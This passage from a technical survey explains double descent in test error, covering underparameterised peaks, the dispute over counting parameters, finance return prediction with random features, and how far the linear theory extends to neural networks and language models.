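The peak in the simulation must then have another source. Kuzborskij and colleagues took inspiration from the set-up of Belkin, Hsu and Xu, in which the smaller models omit relevant features. If the smaller models in the simulation do too, the omitted features act as a residual, which is enough to cause a peak without noise or gradient descent.

They are right that s_r affects training time, and their second theorem, for noisy targets, adds terms that grow as s_r shrinks. Training for longer can separate the two effects. In the original two-mode example, increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 reduces the weak mode's lost signal from 0.78 to 0.08 but raises the residual's contribution from 0.44 to 1.84. A peak due to unfinished training should therefore shrink with more steps, while one due to residuals should grow.

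## Peaks in other places and the dispute over counting parameters

Most of the peaks so far have been at p = n. The exceptions were the alloy models of Transtrum and colleagues, where the order of the features produced several peaks at smaller sizes. Other researchers have constructed examples where they can calculate the peak's location, which need not be p = n. This raises the question of whether p is a sensible measure of complexity. One group of critics argues that double descent appears only because people plot test error against p.

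### Examples that vary along only one direction

Before their work on spiked data, Li and Sonthalia (2023), in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, gave two constructions with a peak at p < n. The simpler one mixes two kinds of example. A share π of the examples have independent normal features of equal variance. The others all lie on one line through the origin, so they vary along only a single direction z. The test error of the pseudoinverse fit then peaks at

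p/n = π.

With 1,000 examples and π = 0.5, the peak is at 500 features. The 500 examples on the line carry information only about the direction z, so the fit in every other direction depends on the 500 ordinary examples. When those examples barely span the space, the smallest singular value falls close to zero, as it does for a random square matrix.

With γ = p/n, Li and Sonthalia's formula gives a variance of σ²πγ/(π − γ) below the peak and σ²π²/(γ − π) above it. In the example, the variance is 0.5σ² at 250 features, 2σ² at 400 and 24.5σ² at 490, and it falls back to 0.5σ² at 1,000 features, where p = n. Holzmüller's lower bound at that point would be 1,000σ², but it doesn't apply because it assumes that X has full rank, and the rank here is at most 501.

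The model never interpolates the noisy data, because one coefficient along z can't match 500 noisy targets. But with about 500 or more features, it fits every ordinary example exactly. So the peak is still at an interpolation threshold, but only for the ordinary half of the data.

### A penalty that moves the peak

The second construction changes how the targets line up with the singular vectors. Each example has a hidden value a, with an average square of 1, and its target is a. Its features are a times a fixed unit vector, plus independent noise of variance 1/p in each feature. The fit is ridge regression with penalty λ = μ², so μ is the square root of the penalty. Li and Sonthalia hold p fixed, vary n, and prove that for large p the test error has a local maximum at

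p/n = 1/(1 + μ²).

For large p, their error formula simplifies to

(1/2p) · [1 + N/√(N² − 4γ)], with N = 1 + (1 + μ²)γ.

Even the best linear model has an error of about 1/p, or 0.001 with 1,000 features, because the features are imperfect measurements of *a*. The peaks are as follows:

| μ | Peak at p/n | Examples n | Test error at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1,010 | 0.0055 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.0012 |
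| 2 | 0.2 | 5,000 | 0.0011 |

A larger penalty moves the peak further from p = n but also flattens it. At μ = 2 the error at the peak is only about 6% above that of the best linear model.

To see why the peak moves, we can treat ridge regression as ordinary least squares with p artificial examples added. Each has the value μ in one feature, zeros elsewhere and a target of zero. The singular values of the enlarged matrix are √(s_i² + μ²), so none is close to zero. But since the artificial targets are all zero, the component of the enlarged target vector along the i-th direction is only (u_i·y)s_i/√(s_i² + μ²), which is smallest for the weak modes. Dividing by the singular value gives the usual ridge factor,

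s_i/(s_i² + μ²).

This factor is largest at s_i = μ, not at s_i = 0. The excess error is proportional to the average of the factor's square, so the error is highest when many singular values are near μ, which requires more than p examples.

Li and Sonthalia tested this explanation by changing one thing at a time. The peak stayed at p = n when they enlarged the singular values of the noise but used no penalty. It moved to p > n when they replaced the singular vectors of the enlarged matrix with random ones, so that the targets had no preferred direction.

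The result also depends on which number varies. With 1,000 examples and a varying number of features, test error had a peak for μ = 0.1 but not for μ = 0.2 or 0.5. The length of the coefficient vector still had a peak for the larger values of μ, so a peak in length does not guarantee one in test error. Li and Sonthalia acknowledge that underparameterised peaks seem limited to special cases.

### Curves with several peaks

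Lin Chen and colleagues showed in 2021 that, by choosing the distribution of each new feature, one can make the test error rise or fall when that feature is added, and so put any number of peaks in chosen places. Li and Sonthalia note that these peaks are in the overparameterised range. Chen and colleagues also proved that double descent cannot occur at p < n when the features are independent and normal with equal variance.

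Several peaks can also arise without such a design. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies data in which some examples don't vary along some directions. It records the variances in a table with a row for each example and a column for each direction, and shows that the zeros in this table determine how many peaks occur and where.

Suppose that half of 1,000 examples vary in all p directions, and the other half vary only in a fixed quarter of them. Only the first 500 examples vary in the remaining three quarters of the directions, so there is a peak when 3p/4 = 500, at about p = 667. The other 500 examples vary in only p/4 directions, so there is another peak when p/4 = 500, at p = 2,000, but there is none at p = n = 1,000.

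Huang and colleagues base the general rule on pairing examples with directions along which they vary, using each example and direction at most once. Bias can appear in any direction that some largest possible pairing leaves out. Variance peaks when the pairing has no slack. If the table has no zeros, the only peak is the classical one at p = n, however unequal the variances are.

Common practices can create such zeros. One is data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered copies of each example. Huang and colleagues made copies by shuffling features within blocks of two or three. Shuffling never changes the sum of a block, so the copies add variation in some directions but not others. The augmented data gave several peaks, compared with one for the original data. They also found two peaks after pooling real gene-expression data with synthetic samples from a generative model,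 which can be less diverse than real samples.

### Least squares on n components

All these constructions change the data or the penalty. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) return to the original experiments and question how parameters are counted on the horizontal axis.

Their argument starts from the fact that, when p > n and X has full rank, the minimum-norm solution makes the same prediction for every input as ordinary least squares on only n features. The features of an example x are its positions v₁·x to v_n·x. The new feature matrix is n-by-n, and the only exact fit gives the i-th position a coefficient of u_i·y/s_i, which is also its coefficient in the pseudoinverse formula.

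The pseudoinverse is therefore principal component regression with all n components kept (or n − 1 components and an intercept if the features are centred). The first step finds the components using only the features. The second uses the targets to fit n coefficients, however far the number of features exceeds n. Adding features changes the components, and in Curth and colleagues' experiments the matrix of components became better conditioned as the number of features grew.

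They therefore split p into k, the number of components in the regression, and p − k, the number of excess features, which only help to form the components. In a standard double descent experiment, k grows until it reaches n, then stops, and the number of excess features starts to grow.

To separate the two, Curth and colleagues repeated Belkin and colleagues' random Fourier feature experiment on 10,000 images from MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits. Increasing k while holding the number of excess features fixed gave a U-shaped curve. Adding excess features while holding k fixed gave an L-shaped curve, which fell and then levelled off. Joining one curve of each kind at k = 10,000 reproduces double descent.

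They then moved the peak by stopping the increase in k at a smaller value and adding excess features from there, so that the error began to fall at that point instead. Stopping early enough removed the peak. Alternating between increasing k and adding excess features produced several peaks, some of them beyond p = n. Some of these models never fitted their training data exactly, so a second descent doesn't require interpolation.

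The switch is easier to see in Belkin and colleagues' experiment with decision trees. They let a single tree grow more leaves until it could grow no further, then averaged more and more trees. Curth and colleagues found that error was U-shaped or L-shaped when plotted against the number of leaves, and L-shaped when plotted against the number of trees. They could again move the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

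The moved peaks in the regression experiment have a different cause from the peak at p = n. When k < n, the fit drops the weak modes of the larger feature matrix, so it is a truncated fit and not the pseudoinverse solution. If truncation starts anywhere on the rising side of the U, it leaves a local maximum there. The much higher peak at k = p = n comes from inverting a very small singular value.

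### Effective parameters

If p is the wrong measure of complexity, we need another one. Curth and colleagues use the fact that each prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets. For the pseudoinverse, the prediction at x is w(x)·y, with weights w(x) = (X⁺)ᵀx. Noise of variance σ² in the targets gives this prediction a variance of σ²‖w(x)‖². They define the effective number of parameters for a set of inputs as

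n × the average of ‖w(x)‖² over those inputs.

For ordinary regression with p ≤ n, this equals p on the training inputs. For a predictor that averages the ten nearest training targets, it is n/10.

The count can be very different on new inputs. If the features are independent and normal with equal variance, the exact variance formula gives an average count of np/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and n²/(p − n − 1) above it. With 100 examples, the two counts are:

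| Features p | Count on training inputs | Count on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 102 |
| 90 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,111 |
| 200 | 100 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 |

Past the threshold, the count on training inputs stays at n, because an exact fit predicts each training example by giving its own target a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. This is why error on fresh targets at the training inputs has no second descent. Curth and colleagues see this as one reason statisticians, who often measured that kind of error, didn't come across the second descent.

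On new inputs, the weights can change as features are added, and they become small far beyond the threshold. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the parameter count computed on new inputs, the second descent turned back toward lower counts, and the curves were roughly U-shaped again.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because the count on new inputs is the variance of the fit multiplied by n/σ², so the new horizontal axis is a rescaled component of the test error. The count alone doesn't determine the error. In the table, the counts for 50 and 200 features are almost the same, but only the larger model loses signal in directions that the training data don't span. For linear regression, we can calculate the count without knowing any targets, which might help in choosing between models.

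### Does the curve contradict classical theory?

The two sides agree on the algebra. Curth and colleagues call their analysis complementary to the exact error formulas of Hastie and others, but they reject the claim that double descent is evidence of a limitation of the classical U-shaped curve.

Whether they are right depends on how we read the classical curve. If we read it as a claim that test error must keep rising as the number of parameters grows, the minimum-norm fit refutes it. If we read it as a description of the trade-off between bias and variance, double descent does not contradict it, because variance falls again beyond the threshold. But the trade-off then gives little guidance on how large a model should be, since we have to calculate a model's variance before we know where it lies on the curve.

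Li and Sonthalia also take Curth and colleagues to imply that regularisation reduces the effective dimension and so moves the peak to a larger p/n, but in Li and Sonthalia's ridge example the peak moves to a smaller p/n. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we measure the effective number of parameters on new inputs. Almost all the excess error in the ridge example is variance, so this number per training example peaks where the error does.

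Andrew Gordon Wilson also thinks that older theory can account for double descent, but for a different reason. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, he argues that a very flexible model can predict well if it has a soft preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well. For example, a model might allow polynomials of degree 15 but penalise the higher-degree coefficients more, rather than ruling out everything above a quadratic. In his simulations, with three functions and varying amounts of data, that penalised polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15.

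Wilson concedes that some established measures of complexity can't explain such results, because they depend on how many patterns a model could fit. He relies instead on an older kind of bound. Suppose that, before seeing the data, we give each solution h in a countable set a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every solution satisfies

test error ≤ training error + Δ√[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)],

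where Δ is the range of possible errors on one example. The bound depends on the weight of the chosen solution but not on how many others were available. A huge model can therefore have a good guarantee if it fits the data with a solution that had a high weight from the start.

The minimum-norm rule is also a soft preference, which helps explain how a model far beyond the threshold can predict well. The rule can't explain the peak, because at p = n there is normally only one exact fit.

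### Forecasting the stock market with 12,000 features

Finance researchers disagree about whether falling error in a very large model means the model has learned something. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) conclude that an analyst should use the largest model they can compute. They predict next month's return on the US stock market from 15 standard variables, such as inflation, the ratio of dividends to prices and the previous month's return. They turn these variables into as many as 12,000 random Fourier features and fit a model on them to as little as the last 12 months of data, so the model can have 1,000 parameters per training example. Their trading strategy holds stocks in proportion to the forecast.

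Their theory resembles Belkin, Hsu and Xu's analysis for features in random order. It assumes that predictive power is spread evenly over the features, so a larger model omits less of it. In his slides *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) attributes the second descent to the coefficient vector getting shorter.

Kelly and colleagues judge a strategy mainly by its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Multiplying every forecast by ten leaves this ratio unchanged but can greatly increase the squared error, so forecasts with a large squared error can still be profitable.

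In data from 1926 to 2020, the squared error spiked near 12 features and fell again beyond that, as the theory predicts. The annual Sharpe ratio generally exceeded 0.4 for the largest models. After an adjustment for holding the market, their excess returns had t-statistics of 2.6 to 2.9 (about 2 is the usual standard for significance). The strategy reduced its holdings before 14 of 15 recessions.

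With 12 months of data, an unpenalised regression on the 15 original variables is close to the threshold, and its Sharpe ratio was −0.11. A heavy ridge penalty raised this to 0.46, almost the same as the 0.47 of the penalised model with 12,000 features. So most of the improvement in the Sharpe ratio didn't require a large model, although the larger model still earned a significant excess return over the smaller one (t = 2.5).

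Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, examines what the unpenalised model can learn from 12 months. Its forecast is w(x)·y, a weighted sum of the last 12 returns, and the weights depend only on the predictor variables. With very many random Fourier features, the dot product between two months approaches

exp(−2‖g − g′‖²),

where g and g′ hold the 15 variables in those months. Months that resemble the present therefore get more weight. Most of the variables change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent ones. When the variables fluctuate more, all past months are less similar and all the weights shrink. The model therefore bets that recent returns will continue, and bets less in volatile times. Nagel calls this a volatility-timed momentum strategy.

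Kelly and colleagues also rescale each feature within the training window. *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance* (Fallahgoul, 2025) proves that this rescaling changes the similarity formula. But Nagel finds that a slightly adjusted formula still produces forecasts whose correlation with the large model's is 0.93.

He then built a momentum strategy by hand, with weights proportional to 12, 11, 10 and so on down to 1, divided by the average variance of the predictors. Its excess return over the market had a t-statistic of 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the 12,000-feature model in the same test. Controlling for the simple strategy left only about a third of the large model's excess return, with a t-statistic of 0.9.

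Nagel tested whether the model had learned momentum from the data by altering the returns so that they tended to reverse instead of continuing. The model's positions still followed recent trends, and its excess returns became negative. He also randomised the predictors in a way that removed most of their information about returns but kept their persistence and volatility. The excess returns were nearly as high as with the original predictors.

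Nagel accepts that, with decades of data, the method could find distant periods that resembled the present and average the returns that followed them. He objects that a 12-month window contains no distant periods. In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the recent criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings, and they distinguish "nominal" from "effective" complexity.

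In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with an even simpler benchmark, the average return over the training window. Unlike Kelly and colleagues, they included an intercept and centred the features. Double descent appeared with windows of 12, 60 and 120 months, but the average had a lower squared error than the exact fit at every model size.

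The formula for equal-variance features explains how error can fall without any learning. If no feature predicts returns, the test error above the threshold is

σ²(1 + 1/(γ − 1)).

This approaches σ² as the model grows, because the slopes shrink towards zero and only the intercept remains. The second descent then occurs because the features contribute less and less to the model's predictions.

Cross-validation led to much the same forecast. With 12-month windows, it selected the largest available penalty in 48% of months. Guo and colleagues measure effective parameters by adding up the ridge multipliers, plus one for the intercept. By this measure, a model with 12,000 features had a median of about 2.5 effective parameters, while an exact fit to 12 months would have 12.

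From 1931 to 2020, the Sharpe ratio was 0.45 for the exact fit, 0.43 for the historical average and 0.51 for holding the market. The exact fit earned a significant excess return over the market (t = 3.2), but the excess return was not significant after 1975, or once they controlled for the historical average (t = 1.5). In a final test, they replaced the features in each training window with those from a randomly chosen period and again chose the penalty by cross-validation. About two thirds of the 100 randomised versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the model with the real features.

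## How far the account carries over to neural networks

A neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so in general there is no fixed matrix X to decompose and no pseudoinverse solution to find. The theory of minimum-norm least squares does apply almost exactly to a network whose weights barely move during training, but it is at best an analogy when the weights move further.

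### Networks that stay close to their starting point

Let f(z; θ) be a network's output for an input z, where θ holds its p weights. Training starts at random weights θ₀ and ends at θ₀ + β. If β is small, then

f(z; θ₀ + β) ≈ f(z; θ₀) + x·β, where x = ∇f(z; θ₀).

The gradient x has one entry per weight, which measures how much the output changes when that weight changes. The right-hand side can depend on z in a complicated way, but it is linear in β. Hastie and colleagues therefore treat training as a linear regression whose features are the entries of x. If the network's initial outputs are close to zero and gradient descent minimises the squared error, β starts at zero and converges to X⁺y, where the rows of X are the gradients at the training inputs. This solution is the exact fit closest to the starting weights.

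The linear approximation is good when the gradient, which supplies the features, changes little during training. A network with two weights shows this. Let f(z) = s(aw − 1)z, where a and w are the weights and s is a fixed scale. Both weights start at 1, so the output starts at 0. The only training example has z = 1 and target 1. The linear approximation predicts that each weight will move by 1/(2s), but an exact fit needs aw = 1 + 1/s. With s = 1, the predicted move is 0.5, but each weight actually moves by 0.414 and the gradient grows by 41%. With s = 100, the predicted move is 0.005, the actual move is 0.00499 and the gradient grows by only 0.5%.

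Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved a general version of this. As Hastie and colleagues summarise it, a suitable scaling makes the linear approximation as accurate as one likes, under some technical conditions. The network must have more weights than there are examples, and multiplying its output by a constant must give another network of the same kind. Great width also leads to this nearly linear training, which researchers call lazy. Huang and Deng describe how, in the limit of infinitely wide, suitably scaled layers, training behaves like regression with a fixed "neural tangent kernel". The kernel is the dot product of the gradients at two inputs, so the kernel matrix for the training data is XXᵀ, and the solution is again Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

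The linear approximation is weakest near the peak. Small singular values give X⁺y a large norm there, so the weights have to move further during training, and a larger scale is needed to keep the network close to linear. The results for very wide networks concern the region far beyond the interpolation threshold, so they are more useful for explaining the second descent than the peak.

The account also depends on the loss. Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, averaged over examples. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering this loss by scaling up its outputs. β then has no finite solution to converge to, and long enough training takes the weights out of the lazy regime.

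The account carries over least well when the network learns features, meaning that its gradients change substantially during training. The matrix X then changes too, so its initial singular values no longer determine the fit, and the final weights need not be the exact fit closest to θ₀. Huang and Deng point out that a lazy network's features hardly change, so the fixed-kernel theory can't describe how a network develops its own representation of the data. Other theories follow the features as they change, but they don't reduce to a single least-squares problem.

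### Fitting only the last layer

A random-features model avoids the approximation. It leaves the early layers at their random starting values and fits only the last layer, so it is exactly a linear regression on nonlinear features. The random Fourier features model used by Belkin and colleagues is one example.

Such features are far from independent, since they are all functions of the same inputs. Hastie and colleagues prove that this dependence sometimes has no effect on the limiting test error. They use normally distributed inputs, random first-layer weights and an activation function with no linear part, such as a shifted absolute value. As the numbers of examples, inputs and features grow together, the test error approaches that of independent normal features with equal variance, and the formula for this limit does not involve the number of inputs.

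Song Mei and Andrea Montanari derived the complete test-error curve for a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer and a ridge penalty on the second. When the penalty is small, the error diverges or rises near the interpolation threshold, according to the summary in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026). Both bias and variance diverge there.

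That seems to contradict the earlier result that lost signal can never blow up. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections* (Bach, 2024) studies a simpler model in which the explanation is easier to see. The model replaces the d original features with m random weighted sums of them and then takes the minimum-norm fit. "Bias" here means all the error that remains when the targets have no noise. As m increases, the variance blows up at m = n and then falls. The bias can be U-shaped below m = n, then also blow up at m = n and fall.

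If m is less than d, the weighted sums can't express the whole signal, and the part they miss acts as a residual, as omitted features do. Bach's bias term blows up because of that residual, not the signal lost in unseen directions.

Bach's model also has a first descent, which the equal-variance model of Belkin, Hsu and Xu lacks when features are added in random order. With 200 training examples and 400 original features of unequal variance, his error curve falls, peaks at m = 200 and falls again. The prediction problem stays the same as m grows, as it does when someone trains larger and larger networks on one dataset.

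All these theorems rely on features that stay fixed, or nearly so. For networks that learn their features, the evidence comes mostly from experiments.

### Peaks in trained networks

In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran, Gal Kaplun and colleagues ran the best-known experiments, which OpenAI presented in *Deep double descent*. In one set, described in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They deliberately mislabelled 15% of the training images and trained for up to 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Double descent appeared both as the networks grew and as training went on. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that the effect was most prominent with added label noise and weaker with early stopping, as we would expect from the theory of linear regression.

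Nakkiran's *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* also puts the peak in test error at the interpolation threshold. For a deep network, we can't determine that threshold from the number of weights. We have to find it by training, and it changes with the length of training and the noise in the labels.

Kubo and colleagues trained three fully connected networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. All three learned the correct labels before the wrong ones. In the largest, the test loss rose between about 100 and 7,000 epochs, while the network was fitting the wrong labels, and then fell again. The other two had no second descent, although they ended up fitting the training data about equally well. As in linear regression, an exact fit is therefore not enough to produce a second descent.

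In its later layers, the largest network separated correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones. Its average response to correctly labelled frogs, for example, became quite different from its average response to mislabelled frogs. This resembles benign overfitting, in which many weak directions absorb the noise, except that here the network created the separation itself. The separation can't fully explain the second descent, because the middle-sized network separated the images to a similar degree without having one.

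#### Double descent without label noise

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a peak in a network whose targets contained no noise. They used a small autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Each input had 10,000 features, each of which was zero with probability 0.999, and the network compressed them into two numbers.

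With few training examples, the network memorised each one, placing them at the corners of a regular polygon in the two-dimensional space. With many examples, it placed five of the features at the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. In between, neither arrangement worked well, and the test loss peaked.

The targets were identical to the inputs, so the irregularity came from the compression. Two numbers can't fully represent 10,000 features, so even the best network of this kind leaves a residual. The singular-value account also requires a residual, but it need not be random.

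In other respects the resemblance is loose. Each input had length one, so a network that always outputs zeros would have a loss of 1. The loss at the peak was about 1.01, a tiny excess compared with that in linear regression. In linear regression, small singular values also make the coefficients and the error spike together, whereas the network's weights were largest at around 30 examples and its test loss began to rise only at around 700.

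Two outside researchers repeated the experiment and found the same overall pattern. One of them, Adam Jermyn, got test losses of up to 5,000 in the middle range, a difference from the original results that neither he nor the authors could explain. He also found that the network switched to general features once it had seen each feature about ten times. Varying the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, did not change the switching point. This threshold depends on how often features occur, which has no obvious counterpart in the condition p = n.

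#### Comparing a ResNet with a linear model

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson compares the two kinds of model directly. He widens the layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of image, and adds features to a linear model in which every feature is the target plus noise. Both show double descent. For each model he also tracks the effective dimensionality,

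Σ λ_i/(λ_i + α),

where α is a constant and the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix that measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. This counts the directions in which the data pin the parameters down firmly. In both models it rises up to the interpolation threshold and then falls along with the test error.

For linear regression, the λ_i are proportional to s_i², so the effective dimensionality is a sum of ridge multipliers. Adding a feature can't lower any eigenvalue of XXᵀ, so it can't lower this sum while α and the scale of the features stay fixed. The fall in effective dimensionality in the linear model would have to come from something else that changes with p, such as a rescaling of the features. Effective dimensionality therefore links the two models less securely than the matching curves suggest.

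Wilson argues that the second descent occurs because flat solutions, where the loss curves little, take up more of the parameter space as a model grows and so become easier to find in training. He thinks it is still an open question why larger networks tend towards simpler solutions.

### Averaging over many networks

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, approach the peak through the theory of encoding data whose source is unknown. They bound the excess test loss of a fitted model by the sum of four costs:

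- the effect of the true source lying outside the model class
- the unavoidable cost, in the worst case, of not knowing the right parameters
- the extra cost of the chosen prior, which is a weighting of the possible parameters made before seeing the data
- the extra cost of predicting with one best-fitting model instead of averaging over all plausible ones.

The unavoidable loss never shrinks as the model class gets larger, so it can't produce a second descent. Cheng and Spiegel suspect that the loss from using a single model produces most of the peak.

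They tested this on CIFAR-10 with image-recognition networks of different widths. At each width they trained eight networks by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. They also ran eight chains of a method that adds random noise to every step, so that the weights move among plausible values. They then averaged the probabilities these chains predicted. With 20% of the labels replaced at random, test loss had a clear peak for the individually trained networks but no pronounced peak for the average.

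In their most informative experiment, all the labels were random. There is nothing to learn, so the best possible prediction gives each class a probability of 1/10, for a cross-entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.303. Every network in the study can make that prediction, so there is no extra loss from the true source lying outside the model class. Near the peak, the individual networks had an average loss of 8.659, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about 1 in 5,800, while their averaged prediction had a loss of 2.303.

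In linear regression, this explanation and the singular-value one agree. If the prior on the coefficients and the noise are both normal, averaging over all plausible coefficients gives exactly the ridge solution, with a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance. The data barely constrain the coefficient along a weak mode, so its plausible values are spread widely around a modest average. The pseudoinverse instead uses the single value that fits the noise, which may be very large.

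The singular-value formula gives more detail for linear models, including the location and height of the peak. Cheng and Spiegel's bound applies to cross-entropy and to networks that learn features, but they didn't calculate most of its terms for their networks and don't claim the bound is close to the true loss. Their lower limit on the extra loss from using a single model also assumes perfect sampling, which finite chains only approximate.

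Their comparison also varies regularisation as well as averaging. The wandering chains had a prior, which acts much like weight decay, while the ordinary networks had no weight decay. The missing peak could therefore be due partly to regularisation. A further experiment helps to separate the two effects, because Cheng and Spiegel averaged ordinary networks that differed only in their random seeds. Averaging 32 of them was enough to remove the peak in classification error with 20% noise. With fully random labels, a smaller peak in the loss remained after averaging 16.

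The same averaging would not change a linear regression with fixed features, because gradient descent from zero reaches X⁺y every time. It does help random-features models, where each run draws new features. So part of the peak in networks seems to come from the random start, and averaging can remove that part. Another part may come from the training data that all the networks share.

### Why language models rarely show the peak

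Scaling studies measure how a language model's loss falls as researchers increase its size, training data and computation. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar offer reasons why double descent generally does not appear in these studies, or in studies of transformers trained on images. Developers regularise their models, both explicitly and through early stopping and stochastic gradient descent, and suitable regularisation removes the peak. The number of parameters may also be a poor measure of a nonlinear model's complexity.

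The way language models are usually trained is another reason. The influential Chinchilla study recommended about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every parameter. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla formula assumes the model sees each piece of text only once. A model trained this way has little chance to fit its training data exactly, so it never comes near an interpolation threshold.

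This may change. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used for training grows fourfold each year while the supply of web text grows by 3%. Developers who run short of new text will have to train on the same text more than once.

#### Repeating a small part of the data

A peak in test loss can appear when some of the training text repeats. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were unique and 10% were copies of a much smaller set. Repeating that set a few times did little damage, and so did repeating it a very large number of times. In between, at roughly 100 repeats, a model with 800 million parameters did nearly as badly as one with 340 million. The damage was greatest where the loss on the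 repeated text approached zero, which is what we would expect at an interpolation threshold for that text alone. When 90% of the tokens were repeats, the test loss of some models fell, rose and fell again during a single training run.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models of 34 to 344 million parameters and more recent training practices, again with 10% repeated tokens. The worst number of repeats raised the test loss by 1.0% to 4.2%. These increases are small compared with the spikes in linear regression, but loss falls slowly as computation increases. At its worst number of repeats, the largest model was only as good as one trained with two thirds of the computation and no repeats.

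They then reproduced the peak in a linear regression that omits some relevant features and contains exact duplicates. Let C_u be the matrix XᵀX for the unique examples and C_d the same matrix for one copy of each repeated example. If each of those appears r times and B = C_u + rC_d, the average test error for fixed features is

‖η‖²[1 + Tr(B⁻¹(C_u + r²C_d)B⁻¹)],

where η holds the coefficients of the omitted features. The r² arises because all r copies of an example have the same residual, so the errors don't average out as they would with r separate examples.

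As r grows and repetition becomes heavy, the trace approaches Tr(C_d⁻¹), provided there are at least as many distinct repeated examples as features. This limit is the sum of 1/s_i² over the singular values of the repeated examples alone, and it is largest when the number of distinct repeated examples equals the number of features. The repeated subset therefore has its own threshold, even when the whole dataset has far more examples than features.

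Chudnovsky and colleagues offer this as an analogue, and its numerical predictions do not match the language model results. With heavy repetition, the most damaging repeated set should be about ten times as large for a linear model with ten times as many features. The largest language model was also ten times the size of the smallest, but its most damaging set was 90 times as large, at 4.5 million tokens compared with about 50,000.

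#### Repeating all of the data

Kim and colleagues trained models for many epochs on the same 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though they tuned the number of epochs for each. The larger model had seven parameters per token. Counting parameters as p and tokens as n, it should have been far beyond p = n, in the second descent, so parameters and tokens evidently don't play those roles.

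When Kim and colleagues also tuned the weight decay, the best value for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting. The loss then fell steadily as model size increased. They note that this agrees with the theory of regression, where a tuned ridge penalty removes double descent. The match is imperfect even for a lazy network, because a ridge penalty on β pulls the weights back towards their starting values, whereas weight decay pulls them towards zero.

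*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) combines a random-features theory with experiments on language models. In the theory, where each model has as many parameters as examples and the targets have no noise, the expected test error eventually grows in proportion to the square root of the training time τ.

The singular values explain this rate. The smallest singular values of a random square matrix are spread roughly evenly just above zero. By time τ, gradient descent has fitted the modes with s_i above about 1/√τ, and the sum of 1/s_i² over those modes is proportional to √τ. Averaging the predictions of several models with different random features divides the growing part of the error by the number of models, so the best time to stop training each one is later.

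The language models behaved in a broadly similar way. Yang and colleagues trained them on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. For a model with 85 million parameters, the test loss reached its minimum after 9 to 14 epochs and then rose. Averaging reduced the rise and delayed the minimum. Four averaged models also had a loss 0.12 to 0.20 lower than a single model with the same total number of parameters.

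But the curves over training time were U-shaped, without a second descent. Among models with 11 to 680 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, larger ones generally reached lower minima, and there was no peak where the number of parameters passed the number of tokens. Measuring each model at its own minimum amounts to early stopping, which could have hidden such a peak. Yang and colleagues say that a quantitative link to their theory would require accounting for feature learning and the optimiser, and establishing which quantities in a transformer correspond to the numbers of features and examples.
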